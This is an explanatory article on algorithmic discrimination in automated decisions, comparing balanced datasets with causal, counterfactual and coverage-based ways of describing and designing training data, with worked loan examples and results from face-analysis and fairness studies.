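# Counterfactual and compositional data design as an alternative to balanced datasets for avoiding algorithmic discrimination

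## Automated decisions, discrimination and training data

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system treats people worse because of a characteristic such as sex, ethnicity, age or disability, or applies a rule that puts people with that characteristic at an unjustified disadvantage. Lenders, employers, hospitals and police forces use automated systems to score loan applications, sort job applicants, read scans and match faces. Most of these systems learn from records of earlier cases, so their results depend heavily on what the records contain and whom they leave out. The usual remedy is a balanced dataset, in which chosen groups appear equally often or in fixed proportions. Two other approaches have developed largely separately. In one, which comes from causal inference, researchers ask how a record would have looked if the person's sex or ethnicity had been different, and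 add or repair records accordingly. In the other, researchers try to learn about groups missing from the data through the attributes they share with groups that are present.

Suppose a lender has ten years of loan files. Each file records an applicant's features, written X, such as income, debts and years in the job, and an outcome, written Y, such as whether a clerk approved the loan. Training begins with a function that turns features into a score. A computer repeatedly adjusts the function's parameters until the scores are as close as possible, on average over all the files, to the recorded outcomes. When a new applicant arrives, the lender runs the function on her features and compares the score with a cutoff. The decision, written Ŷ, is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. A rule about women or about a certain district can end up in the parameters without anyone writing it down, because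 it helped to reproduce the recorded outcomes.

Three faults in the files can make the model discriminate. If a group is scarce, the model can be badly wrong about its members with little effect on the average error that training minimises. If most applicants from one district applied during a recession, the model may learn a misleading association between the district and default. If clerks turned down good applicants because of their ethnicity, the recorded outcomes are wrong, which is called label bias, and a model that reproduces them perfectly also reproduces the discrimination.

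More data does not fix all of these problems. *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu, 2023) treats scarcity and label bias as two different mismatches between the training data and the test data, on which a fair model should perform well. Scarcity means that the share of each group, defined by a characteristic A, differs between the two datasets (P_train(A) ≠ P_test(A)). Reweighting the records or dropping some from the majority can correct this. Label bias means that the distribution of outcomes Y for people with the same features X and the same A differs between the two datasets (P_train(Y | X, A) ≠ P_test(Y | X, A)). Collecting more records from the same decision-makers would not correct this, because the new labels would have the same bias.

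### Direct and indirect discrimination

A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as sex, ethnicity, age or disability, that a decision may not lawfully or fairly be based on. A *proxy* is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute. For example, a postcode may be a proxy for ethnicity. An *intersectional group* consists of people who share a particular combination of protected attributes, such as women over 60 from one ethnic group.

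Direct discrimination (disparate treatment in US law) means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) describes one way to prove it, which is to show that a person in a similar situation but outside the protected group would have fared better. Indirect discrimination (disparate impact in US law) occurs when a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages a protected group more than others and the decision-maker cannot justify it. An American employer can defend such a rule as a "business necessity" by showing that it is relevant to the job. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the US Supreme Court accepted a promotion exam on this ground although its results were associated with race.

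Grabowicz and colleagues illustrate the difference with three clerks who set interest rates. A fair clerk charges β₀ − x₁, a base rate less an amount for the applicant's relative salary. A clerk who discriminates directly charges β₀ − x₁ + z, where z is negative for white applicants and positive for everyone else. A third clerk, who receives applications online and cannot see race, charges β₀ − x₁ + x₂, using the postcode or first name, encoded as x₂, in place of z. US banks did something similar when they refused loans to whole neighbourhoods with large minority populations, a practice known as redlining. A model can also discriminate this way without anyone intending it. If it is trained on the second clerk's files with the race column deleted, it may put weight on the postcode because the postcode helps to predict what that clerk charged. Deleting the protected attribute is therefore a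 poor safeguard, and with enough seemingly neutral features a model can often reconstruct the attribute quite accurately.

US law on indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, is changing fast. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the federal rules on credit discrimination, denied in an April 2026 rule that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* explains the change, which has effect from 21 July. In employment, the doctrine remains part of the Civil Rights Act. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that enforces that act, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the old test for any screening device, whether it measures what the job requires, applies equally to software that scores résumés. A disparate-impact case headed to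 the Supreme Court may also affect employment law, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*.

Intersectional groups get less protection than groups defined by a single attribute. Grabowicz and colleagues note that the law rarely has a mechanism for protecting them, and that a model can pass separate tests for race and sex discrimination while discriminating against Black women.

### The face-analysis audit of 2018

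The best-known demonstration of that problem concerns software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Two existing collections of test photographs were of little use for the purpose, since lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist settled the skin-type labels. These were the error rates, in per cent:

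| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Darker-skinned women appeared in 21.3% of the portraits and accounted for more than 60% of each product's errors. The Face++ row shows why checking sex and skin type separately would have been misleading. The product failed on 16.5% of darker-skinned people overall, but nearly all of its errors were on women, and it did better on darker-skinned men than on any other group.

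The gap persisted among the South African portraits alone. Buolamwini and Gebru checked these separately because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. The South African portraits were comparable in quality to the European ones and included both lighter and darker faces. In this subset, error rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 23.8% to 36.0%, and Microsoft's product made no errors on anyone else. None of the companies disclosed its training data, so the audit could not establish the cause, though a scarcity of darker-skinned women in that data remained a plausible inference.

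The inference later gained some support. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that Microsoft quickly and sharply improved its results for Black women by balancing its datasets. In the related task of face recognition, deciding whether two photographs show the same person, the report says accuracy has risen a great deal but large relative gaps remain. In tests by the US standards agency NIST, the most accurate system as of March 2025 wrongly matched two different Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 about once in 15,000 attempts, and two different West African women over 65 about once in 50. Across the ten best systems, false matches were on average about 23 times as frequent for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. Ratios like these are noisy for small groups, and photographs from different countries differ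 in ways other than the faces. The report also cites the chief scientist of one leading company, who said the gap between racial groups in practice is closer to a factor of 1.5.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page, which summarises the agency's face recognition tests, notes that false match rates vary between demographic groups even when image quality is good. It gives under-representation in the training images as one possible reason.

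British police have had the same problem. The search tool for the police national database, tested at one of its lower settings, had a false positive rate of 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The Home Office has since bought a replacement that produced no false positives for any group over a range of settings, as Biometric Update reports in *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. That is an improvement if forces are using it, but a UK Parliament committee has written to ask whether, outside a pilot, they still run the old algorithm.

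The face datasets available to researchers have changed less than the products. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) describes an audit of widely used face datasets on a ten-point skin tone scale. None had a significant share of the five darkest tones, not even FairFace and FACET, which were built for fairness testing. A classifier assigned the tones, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain.

### Three measures of fairness

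The table above compares error rates, which is only one way to compare groups. Research on the subject often uses three measures. In each, Y is the true or recorded outcome, Ŷ is the decision, and a and b are any two values of the protected attribute A.

*Demographic parity* requires equal rates of favourable decisions:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Example: a lender approves 60% of the women who apply and 60% of the men.

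*Equalized odds* requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Example: a lender approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 10% of those who would default, among women and men alike.

*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on whichever group g the model handles worst:

min over g of P(Ŷ = Y | G = g)

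Example: Microsoft's product in the 2018 audit was 93.7% accurate overall, and its worst-group accuracy was 79.2%.

A lender usually cannot satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds. Let p be the share of a group that would repay. Under equalized odds, the group's approval rate is TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With the rates from the example, the approval rate is 73% for a group in which 90% would repay and 59% for a group in which 70% would repay. The approval rates are equal, as demographic parity requires, only if p is the same in both groups or if TPR equals FPR, which would mean that applicants who would repay are no more likely to be approved than those who would not.

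Equalized odds and worst-group accuracy can miss label bias because both treat the recorded Y as correct. A model trained on prejudiced decisions and tested on more of them can therefore score well on either measure. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it does not use Y, but it also rules out differences between groups that a business necessity might justify.

All three are limited because they compare frequencies, and different causes can produce the same frequencies. Plečko and Bareinboim use the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where the six largest departments together admitted about 44% of the men who applied and about 30% of the women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most of their applicants. A university that marked women down because of their sex could have produced the same gap. Plečko and Bareinboim show that statistical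 measures alone cannot distinguish between such mechanisms, even with unlimited data.

### A causal model of a loan decision

To tell the mechanisms apart, one has to state them. A *structural causal model* is a set of equations saying how each variable is produced from its causes and from unobserved background factors. Formally it has four parts: the observed variables V, the background variables U, a function for each observed variable, and a probability distribution P(u) over the background variables. For a lender, a small model might contain sex A, income X and the decision D, whether a clerk or a computer makes it:

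A ← U_A

X ← f_X(A, U_X)

D ← f_D(A, X, U_D)

The arrows denote assignment. Sex affects income in this model, and a rise in income does nothing to a person's sex. U_X stands for everything apart from sex that bears on income, such as schooling, hours and luck, while U_D covers whatever else sways the decision. Drawn as a graph, the model has one arrow from sex straight to the decision and a second route that runs through income:

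A → D and A → X → D

The straight arrow corresponds to direct discrimination. The path through income may amount to indirect discrimination, depending on whether the lender can justify using income. Leaving an arrow out is also an assumption, often a stronger one than including it.

One can use such a model to answer questions about an individual. Suppose the lender refused a woman a loan, and she wants to know what would have happened if she had been a man. Working out the answer takes three steps.

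1. Infer the background factors from her record (*abduction*). Given her sex, her income and the refusal, work out which values of U_X and U_D fit. If she earns more than most women in the files, her U_X is probably high. Sometimes the record pins down a single value, and otherwise it leaves a range with probabilities attached.
2. Change the attribute (*action*). Replace the equation for A with the value "man". Every other equation stays as it was, and so do the background factors just inferred.
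3. Recompute what follows (*prediction*). Run the remaining equations in order. Her old U_X and the new A give a new income, and the new income, the new A and her old U_D give a new decision.

The result is a counterfactual record. It usually differs from the record produced by changing only the sex column, because in this model a man with her background would have had a different income. Changing only that column tests the narrower effect of sex when the other features stay fixed. Grabowicz and colleagues define direct discrimination as an unlawful effect of the protected attribute under that condition. In the lender's notation, the effect is E[D_{a′,x} − D_{a,x}], the average change in the decision when sex changes from a to a′ and income remains at x.

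The counterfactual answers depend on the equations, which the loan files do not supply. Two models can share a graph, fit every record and predict the same outcome for every experiment, yet lead to different answers about this woman. Someone who knows how incomes and lending decisions come about has to propose the equations and defend them. Collecting a balanced dataset requires no such theory, but it does require equal numbers of people from every group, and each added attribute multiplies the number of groups to fill. Can a careful description of the data, combined with reasoning about how its records might have been different, replace collecting equal numbers from every group?

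## What balancing a dataset does, what it costs and when it fails

A lender who wants to balance ten years of loan files has to decide what should be equal. The lender can balance the groups, for example by keeping as many women as men, or balance the outcomes by keeping as many refusals as approvals. *Joint balancing* means resampling or reweighting the files so that the outcome and the protected attribute are statistically independent, which gives women and men the same approval rate in the training data.

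Balancing only the groups or only the outcomes takes fewer labels, but it leaves the link between group and outcome in place. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that it can even upset an existing balance. In their example, scaled up to 120 files, the lender approved 30 of 60 men and refused the other 30 men and all 60 women. To even out the outcomes, it drops 60 of the 90 refusals at random. This leaves about 10 refused men and 20 refused women alongside the 30 approved men, so men now make up about two thirds of the files, up from half.

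Joint balancing works on *cells*, the combinations of group and outcome. Write P for the original distribution and Z for the protected attribute, with X and Y as before. The balanced distribution Q is

Q(X, Y, Z) = P(X, Y, Z) × P(Y) P(Z) / P(Y, Z)

The fraction is a weight. Its numerator is the share of the files that a cell would hold if outcome and group were unrelated, and its denominator is the share the cell actually holds. Here are the weights for an invented set of 1,000 files:

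| Cell | Files | Files if sex and outcome were unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, approved | 420 | 360 | 0.86 |
| Men, refused | 180 | 240 | 1.33 |
| Women, approved | 180 | 240 | 1.33 |
| Women, refused | 220 | 160 | 0.73 |

Before weighting, the approval rate is 70% for men and 45% for women. Afterwards it is 60% for both, and men still make up 60% of the files.

The lender can reach Q by dropping records from overfull cells, duplicating records in underfull ones, sampling records with these weights, or multiplying each record's error by its weight during training. A common variant puts the same number of records in every cell. This also makes Y and Z independent, but it changes the overall shares of women and of approvals.

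None of these methods changes the distribution of the data within a cell, so the incomes of refused women are distributed the same way before and after balancing. If the lender has files on only four disabled women over 60, counting each file a hundred times adds no information about that group.

### Where simple balancing works

Balancing is simple but often works well. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tests it on four benchmarks in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the correct answer. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to say whether someone is blond, and the training data contains 22,880 blond women but only 1,387 blond men. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In MultiNLI, the task is to say whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never"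 suggest a contradiction. In CivilComments, the task is to say whether an online comment is toxic, and comments that mention an identity such as "Muslim" or "female" are toxic more often than others.

Idrissi and colleagues treated each combination of answer and cue as a group. They either weighted the groups equally or dropped records at random until every group was as small as the smallest. For comparison they used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), a more complex method that keeps shifting weight during training towards the group with the highest error. These were the worst-group accuracies, in per cent:

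| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Equal weights for groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Dropping records | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI. On the other datasets, the differences between the three methods that use group labels were within the margin of error, and training was about seven times as fast when dropping records as when using group DRO.

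On CelebA, dropping records left only 5,548 of 162,770 photographs, but the model did better after losing 97% of its data. This is probably because a large neural network can memorise exceptions. It can use sex as a shortcut for most of the photographs, memorise the 1,387 blond men, and reach zero training error without learning to recognise blond hair on a man. Once the groups are equal in size, sex no longer predicts hair colour. Weighting has a similar effect at first, but in a simulation by Idrissi and colleagues the benefit faded as training went on, so the developer has to stop training at the right moment.

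*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that cutting all groups to the same size lowers the error of the worst-off group for support vector machines if the data has heavy tails, meaning that extreme examples are fairly common. Support vector machines are classifiers whose boundary depends on the most extreme examples. A large group contains more of these than a small one, and they can push the boundary too far towards the small group.

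Simple balancing still requires group labels, though mostly in the data used to choose between trained models. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 points for models trained on data balanced by dropping records and by 15.6 points for models trained the ordinary way.

### The cost of filling every cell

Those benchmarks have only four or six cells each, but combining protected attributes produces many more. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status make 2 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 80 groups, and a yes-or-no outcome doubles that to 160 cells. At 100 records a cell, the lender needs 16,000 records, which a large bank could easily have.

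The rarest combinations of attributes and outcome are the hardest to fill, and a combination can be very rare even when none of its attributes is especially rare by itself. Suppose women are 50% of a lender's applicants, one ethnic group is 4%, the oldest age band is 25%, disabled people are 20%, and the lender approves half of all applications. If these are independent, approved disabled women from that ethnic group and age band make up 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0005 of applicants, or 0.05%. The lender would have to draw about 200,000 applicants at random to get 100 of them.

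Each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of cells. Forty such attributes produce 2⁴⁰ cells, over a trillion, which is more than a hundred times the number of people alive. Most of those cells would be empty however much the lender spent, so at that scale any workable method has to learn from a fraction of them.

Looking for people from scarce groups is cheaper than drawing at random but still expensive. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes how Sony AI did this for its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Sony hired data vendors, who recruited people online to submit photographs of themselves and report their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. Everyone pictured signed a consent form and can withdraw without losing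 the payment, which for the median person was 12 times the local minimum wage.

The vendors collected 28,703 images for about $308,500. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total is roughly $74 per published image, excluding the salaries of 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project at various points over two to three years.

Even so, the dataset is uneven. According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), Sony specified roughly equal numbers for 50 groups based on age, pronouns and ancestry, but the images it received over-represent younger people and people of African or Asian ancestry, and under-represent older people. Dividing the images by age band, pronouns, ancestry subregion and skin tone gives 1,234 groups, of which the largest has 1,129 images and the median has 9. Xiang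 and colleagues point out that paying more for scarce groups also gives people a reason to lie about which group they belong to.

FHIBE is for testing models, and its terms allow training on it only to develop methods of detecting or reducing bias. Training sets are often far larger than FHIBE. At its collection price of $10.75 an image, excluding fixed costs, a billion images would cost more than $10 billion. A balanced test set is therefore a much more realistic goal than a balanced training set.

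### Equal counts, unequal predictions

A model can discriminate even if it learns from perfectly balanced data. In *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) show this with four records, one for each combination of sex and outcome (favourable or unfavourable). The records also include a performance rating, which is high for the woman with the favourable outcome and low for the other three people. A model without access to sex does best by predicting a favourable outcome only for people with a high rating. It gets three of the four people right, but it gives a favourable prediction to half of the women and none of the men, because the rating distinguishes between the two women but not between the two men.

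Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, found something similar in real photographs. They used COCO, whose labels are everyday objects, and imSitu, whose labels are actions such as cooking. They trained some classifiers on the original images and others on subsets in which each label appeared about as often with men as with women. They then trained a second program to guess the pictured person's gender from the classifier's outputs alone.

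The guesser can do better than chance, which is 50%, simply because some objects appear more often with women. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues also had a program guess gender from the true labels, after adding random errors until those labels were as inaccurate as the classifier's. They called the difference between the two success rates *bias amplification*.

| Training data | Images | Correct guesses from the classifier (%) | Correct guesses from equally inaccurate labels (%) | Difference (points) |
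|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 70.5 | 60.5 | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 63.2 | 52.9 | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 76.9 | 56.5 | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 74.8 | 53.2 | 21.6 |

Balancing removed most of the information about gender from the labels but did not reduce the amplification. It also left so few images that the COCO classifier's F1 score, which combines how many objects it finds with how often it is right, fell from 53.8 to 42.9.

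The method may exaggerate the differences because the guesser received the classifier's numerical scores but only yes-or-no labels, and scores can carry more information than labels. That would affect the original and the balanced data alike, so it does not explain why balancing failed to help.

Wang and colleagues suspect that unlabelled cues can bias a classifier even when its dataset is balanced. Suppose a dataset has equally many pictures of men and women cooking, but children are often present when someone cooks. The classifier may learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women across the whole dataset, the classifier will then predict cooking too often in pictures of women.

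There are a great many such cues. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, trained classifiers to tell pictures of women from pictures of men while hiding more and more of each picture. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the classifier ranks a random picture of a woman and a random picture of a man in the right order. A score of 50% is guessing. On COCO, the results were as follows:

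| What the classifier could use | AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4 |
| A list of the labelled objects | 75.4 |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8 |
| The average amounts of red, green and blue | 58.0 |

Average colour is informative, probably because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear in close-up. Balancing the numbers of men and women led to similar results. Meister and colleagues stress that such a cue is not necessarily harmful, and that a model trained for another task may never use it. But nobody can list every such cue, so nobody can balance a dataset on all of them.

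In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, on a billion image-caption pairs each. In one version of the data, men and women appeared equally often and gender was uncorrelated with occupation. In another, gender was also uncorrelated with proxies such as "computer" and "briefcase". They balanced the proxies because a model might link pilots with men, even if the two are uncorrelated in the data, since cockpits resemble machines and machines are correlated with men elsewhere in the data.

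Balancing reduced two kinds of bias: a general preference for "man" over "woman" in pictures that give no reason for either, and the association of particular occupations with one gender. Including the proxies reduced the general preference further in some models but made the occupational bias worse, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many constraints at once. Using balanced data in only the last tenth of training corrected most of the general preference, while the occupational bias fell gradually as more of the training used balanced data. Image classification improved but the matching of images with captions got worse, although better data filtering and a newer architecture seemed to fix this. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but is "insufficient for obtaining fair behavior downstream".

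Their algorithm is much less demanding than filling cells, because it only adjusts averages and correlations between pairs of attributes. Forty attributes form 780 pairs, compared with a trillion combinations. The algorithm discarded about 10% of the examples. But it can leave discrimination against intersectional groups in place. For example, if a dataset has equal numbers of young women, older women, young men and older men, and a lender approves only the young women and older men, approval is uncorrelated with both sex and age, yet young men and older women never get a loan.

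### How the causes of the data decide the result

Schrouff and colleagues explain these mixed results by how the data were generated. They divide the features into a core part causally connected to the outcome but not to Z, a second part connected only to Z, and an entangled part connected to both. A fair and reliable model should use only the core. They built four tasks with different causal graphs, trained models on jointly balanced data, and tested them on data in which Y and Z were unrelated. The results appear below, with two models trained without joint balancing for comparison. The equalized odds gap is zero if error rates are the same for both values of Z.

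| Task | Training data | Accuracy on similar data (%) | Accuracy with Y and Z unrelated (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Original | 93.7 | 71.7 | 38.0 | 0.54 |
| Digits | Jointly balanced | 87.1 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 0.02 |
| Reviews | Outcomes balanced | 65.8 | 55.8 | 9.2 | 0.54 |
| Reviews | Jointly balanced | 57.4 | 58.3 | 39.9 | 0.06 |
| Digits with a second hidden factor | Jointly balanced | 76.9 | 64.7 | 55.5 | 0.09 |
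| Digits with an entangled signal | Jointly balanced | 90.3 | 67.2 | 0.0 | 0.55 |

**Digits.** The model has to say whether a handwritten digit is above or below 5. The top of each image is covered in red or blue noise, and in the original data the colour usually matches the answer. The graph is

core ← Y ← U → Z → colour

where the core is the shape of the digit and U is an unobserved common cause. Balancing works here, and a few lines of algebra show why. Write C for the core and S for the colour. Once Y is known, the shape tells nothing further about Z, and once Z is known, the colour tells nothing further about the digit. Therefore

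Q(C, S, Y) = P(C | Y) P(Y) × Σ_Z P(S | Z) P(Z) = P(C, Y) × P(S)

The colour has become a separate factor, so using it doesn't improve a model's predictions. Schrouff and colleagues could no longer recover the colour from the model's internal representation.

**Reviews.** In this task, the model predicts from the text of an Amazon review whether readers found it helpful. The arrow between core and outcome points the other way, because the text affects the rating:

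core → Y ← U → Z → altered words

Z is an artificial change to common words, such as "thexxxx" or "theyyyy" for "the". Joint balancing improved worst-group accuracy but created a new problem. A loan example makes it easier to see. Suppose half the applicants in each of two equally large groups, A and B, have strong finances, but people in group A more often have relatives who help them with repayments:

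| Repayment rate | Strong finances | Weak finances | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Group B | 70% | 30% | 50% |

Joint balancing brings both groups to the overall repayment rate of 65% by giving more weight to people in B who repaid, most of whom have strong finances, and to people in A who defaulted, most of whom have weak finances. As a result, 56% of group B and only 45% of group A have strong finances in the weighted data, although the true figure is 50% for both. Among people with weak finances, 52% of A and 44% of B now repay, so group membership still helps predict repayment and a model can still gain from using a proxy for it.

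The fall in accuracy from 65.8% to 57.4% overstates the effect of balancing, because the first model relied partly on the altered words and its accuracy dropped to 55.8% when they no longer helped. A further experiment gives better evidence that balancing reduced accuracy in this task. Schrouff and colleagues trained models with a penalty for predictions that depended on Z. At similar penalty strengths, models trained on the original data were more accurate than models trained on the balanced data.

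Balancing can also fail when the data contain a second hidden factor. In one experiment, the digit images contain a green cross on the left or right, and its position is correlated with both the answer and the colour. After the answer is balanced against the colour, the cross still predicts the answer, so the model uses it and fails when the correlation disappears. Adding a penalty lowered worst-group accuracy further, to chance level. The penalty discouraged the model from using anything related to colour, and Schrouff and colleagues think the model then relied on the cross alone. The children in the cooking pictures may be a hidden factor of the same kind.

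**An entangled signal.** In the last task, the colour depends on Y and Z together, so balancing Y against Z cannot separate their effects. Suppose an applicant's file shows a career gap if she lost a job through poor work (Y = 1) or took parental leave (Z = 1), and each is true of half the applicants, independently. Three quarters of the applicants have a gap, and two thirds of those lost a job through poor work. The best prediction is therefore a risk of 2/3 for anyone with a gap and 0 for everyone else. All the applicants who took leave have a gap, so their average predicted risk is 2/3. Only half of the others have one, so their average is 1/3. Applicants who took leave are therefore rated twice as risky as the others, even though the data is balanced. In the digit task, a moderate penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy, although the same remedy did harm when there was a second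 hidden factor.

Schrouff and colleagues also tried to diagnose a real case, the blond-hair task from CelebA. Joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31% to 67%, and starting from a model already trained on other images raised it to 73%, still well below the overall accuracy of 87%. A penalty on the original data lowered worst-group accuracy to 15%. These results resemble those from the green-cross task, so they suspect another hidden factor, which they could not identify. The right remedy depends on the causal graph, which is a reason to record the assumed causes of a dataset along with its counts.

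### Scarcity compared with label bias

All of these experiments take the recorded outcomes as correct. Suppose that in the earlier set of 1,000 loan files, 60 of the 220 refusals of women were due to a clerk's prejudice. Joint balancing reduces the weight of all 220 equally, including the 160 that were justified, and leaves the 60 good applicants labelled as bad ones.

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared how much harm these three faults do. They used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as income, credit and reoffending, and two sets of medical images. They removed part or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, switched some of its favourable labels to unfavourable, and made proxies stronger or weaker, then tested the models on unaltered data. Leaving people out led to less discrimination than researchers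 usually assume, while label bias combined with proxies could do far more harm.

This makes sense if the same features predict the outcome similarly in every group. A model trained on men's incomes and debts may then work fairly well on women's loan applications. Label bias, by contrast, does not shrink as the data grows, and strong proxies pass it on even when the protected attribute is left out. The test data came from the original datasets, so any prejudice already in those labels went unmeasured. Scarcity may also matter more in tasks such as face analysis, where the features themselves differ between groups, and Microsoft's improvement after balancing its data fits that explanation. But for a lender whose files come from prejudiced clerks, correcting the recorded outcomes is likely to do more good than recruiting thousands more applicants.

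## Describing a dataset by its attributes, gaps and causes

Before deciding whether to recruit more applicants or correct old decisions, a lender needs to know who is missing from its files, where the recorded outcomes came from and why they differ between groups. A *dataset description* is a structured record of this information, covering the dataset's attributes, the number of records with each combination of them, the origin of the data and the assumed causes of its values.

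### Counting combinations

Counts of single attributes are easy to publish but hide intersectional groups, while a full list of combinations can be as long as the dataset itself. Moskovitch and Jagadish (2020), in *Patterns Count-Based Labels for Datasets*, propose a compromise modelled on the nutrition labels on food. The label gives the count of every single value, plus the count of every combination of a few chosen attributes. Readers estimate all other counts by assuming that the remaining attributes are independent:

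estimated count = count of the group's values on the chosen attributes × product of the shares of its other values

Their main example is the COMPAS dataset, 60,843 records of American defendants whose risk of reoffending a commercial program had scored. The label lists 390 records for widowed people and stores a combined count of 1,731 for Hispanic women. The estimate for widowed Hispanic women is therefore 1,731 × 390/60,843, or about 11. Without the combined count, a reader would have to estimate the number of Hispanic women from the totals for women (13,329) and Hispanic people (8,742), which gives 13,329 × 8,742/60,843 ≈ 1,915, or 11% too high.

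Moskovitch and Jagadish wrote a program that searches for the attributes whose combinations are most worth storing. They tested it on a version of COMPAS with 17 attributes, estimating the count of every full combination in the data. With 87 stored combinations, the largest error was 378 records, or 0.6% of the dataset. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average and 101 at worst. A random sample of similar size did worse, with factors of 5.0 and 387. These estimates can point to likely gaps, but somebody then has to check the exact counts.

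The program minimises the largest error in absolute numbers, which favours common combinations over rare ones. For COMPAS, it chose six attributes related to risk scores and supervision, none of them protected. A lender looking for scarce intersectional groups should probably store combinations of protected attributes, even if the other estimates get worse.

### Finding the gaps

Anyone who holds the full data can search for gaps directly, but a list of every scarce combination of attributes soon becomes unreadable. A dataset with too few widowed Hispanic people also has too few widowed Hispanic women, widowed Hispanic people over 60, and so on. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) therefore lists only the most general gaps. A combination goes on the list if it has fewer records than a chosen threshold, but dropping any one of its attributes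 raises the count to at least the threshold.

They searched a smaller version of COMPAS, covering 6,889 people, by sex, age, race and marital status. With a threshold of ten records, each value had enough records on its own, but there were 65 general gaps, 19 of them involving only two attributes. For example, there were only two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had offended several times.

To measure the effect of a gap, Asudeh and colleagues trained a model to predict reoffending and tested it on 20 of the 100 Hispanic women in the data. They added the other 80 to the training data in steps of 20. Overall accuracy stayed at 76%. Accuracy for Hispanic women was below 50% when the training data included none and rose as more were added, with smaller gains after about 40. The figures for Hispanic women are rough because, with only 20 in the test, each one changes the accuracy by five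 percentage points.

A single new record can help fill several gaps. Finding the smallest set of records that fills all of them is computationally hard, so Asudeh and colleagues use an algorithm that repeatedly picks the kind of person whose record would fill the most remaining gaps. For the two-attribute gaps in COMPAS, it picked five kinds of people, such as widowed Hispanic people aged 20 to 40. A human expert must first decide which attributes matter and which combinations are unrealistic.

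### Including every pair without every group

Software engineers use a similar idea to choose tests. A *covering array* is a set of combinations that includes every pair of values at least once, or every triple in a stronger version. For example, sex, age and disability status, with two values each, make eight groups, but these four include every pair:

| Sex | Age | Disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Under 60 | No |
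| Man | 60 or over | Yes |
| Woman | Under 60 | Yes |
| Woman | 60 or over | No |

Women over 60, disabled women and disabled people over 60 all appear in the table, but disabled women over 60 do not.

The lender with two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status has 80 possible groups. It can include every pair of attribute values with 20 of those groups, and every triple with 40. At 100 approvals and 100 refusals per group, that takes 4,000 records for pairs or 8,000 for triples, compared with 16,000 for all 80 groups.

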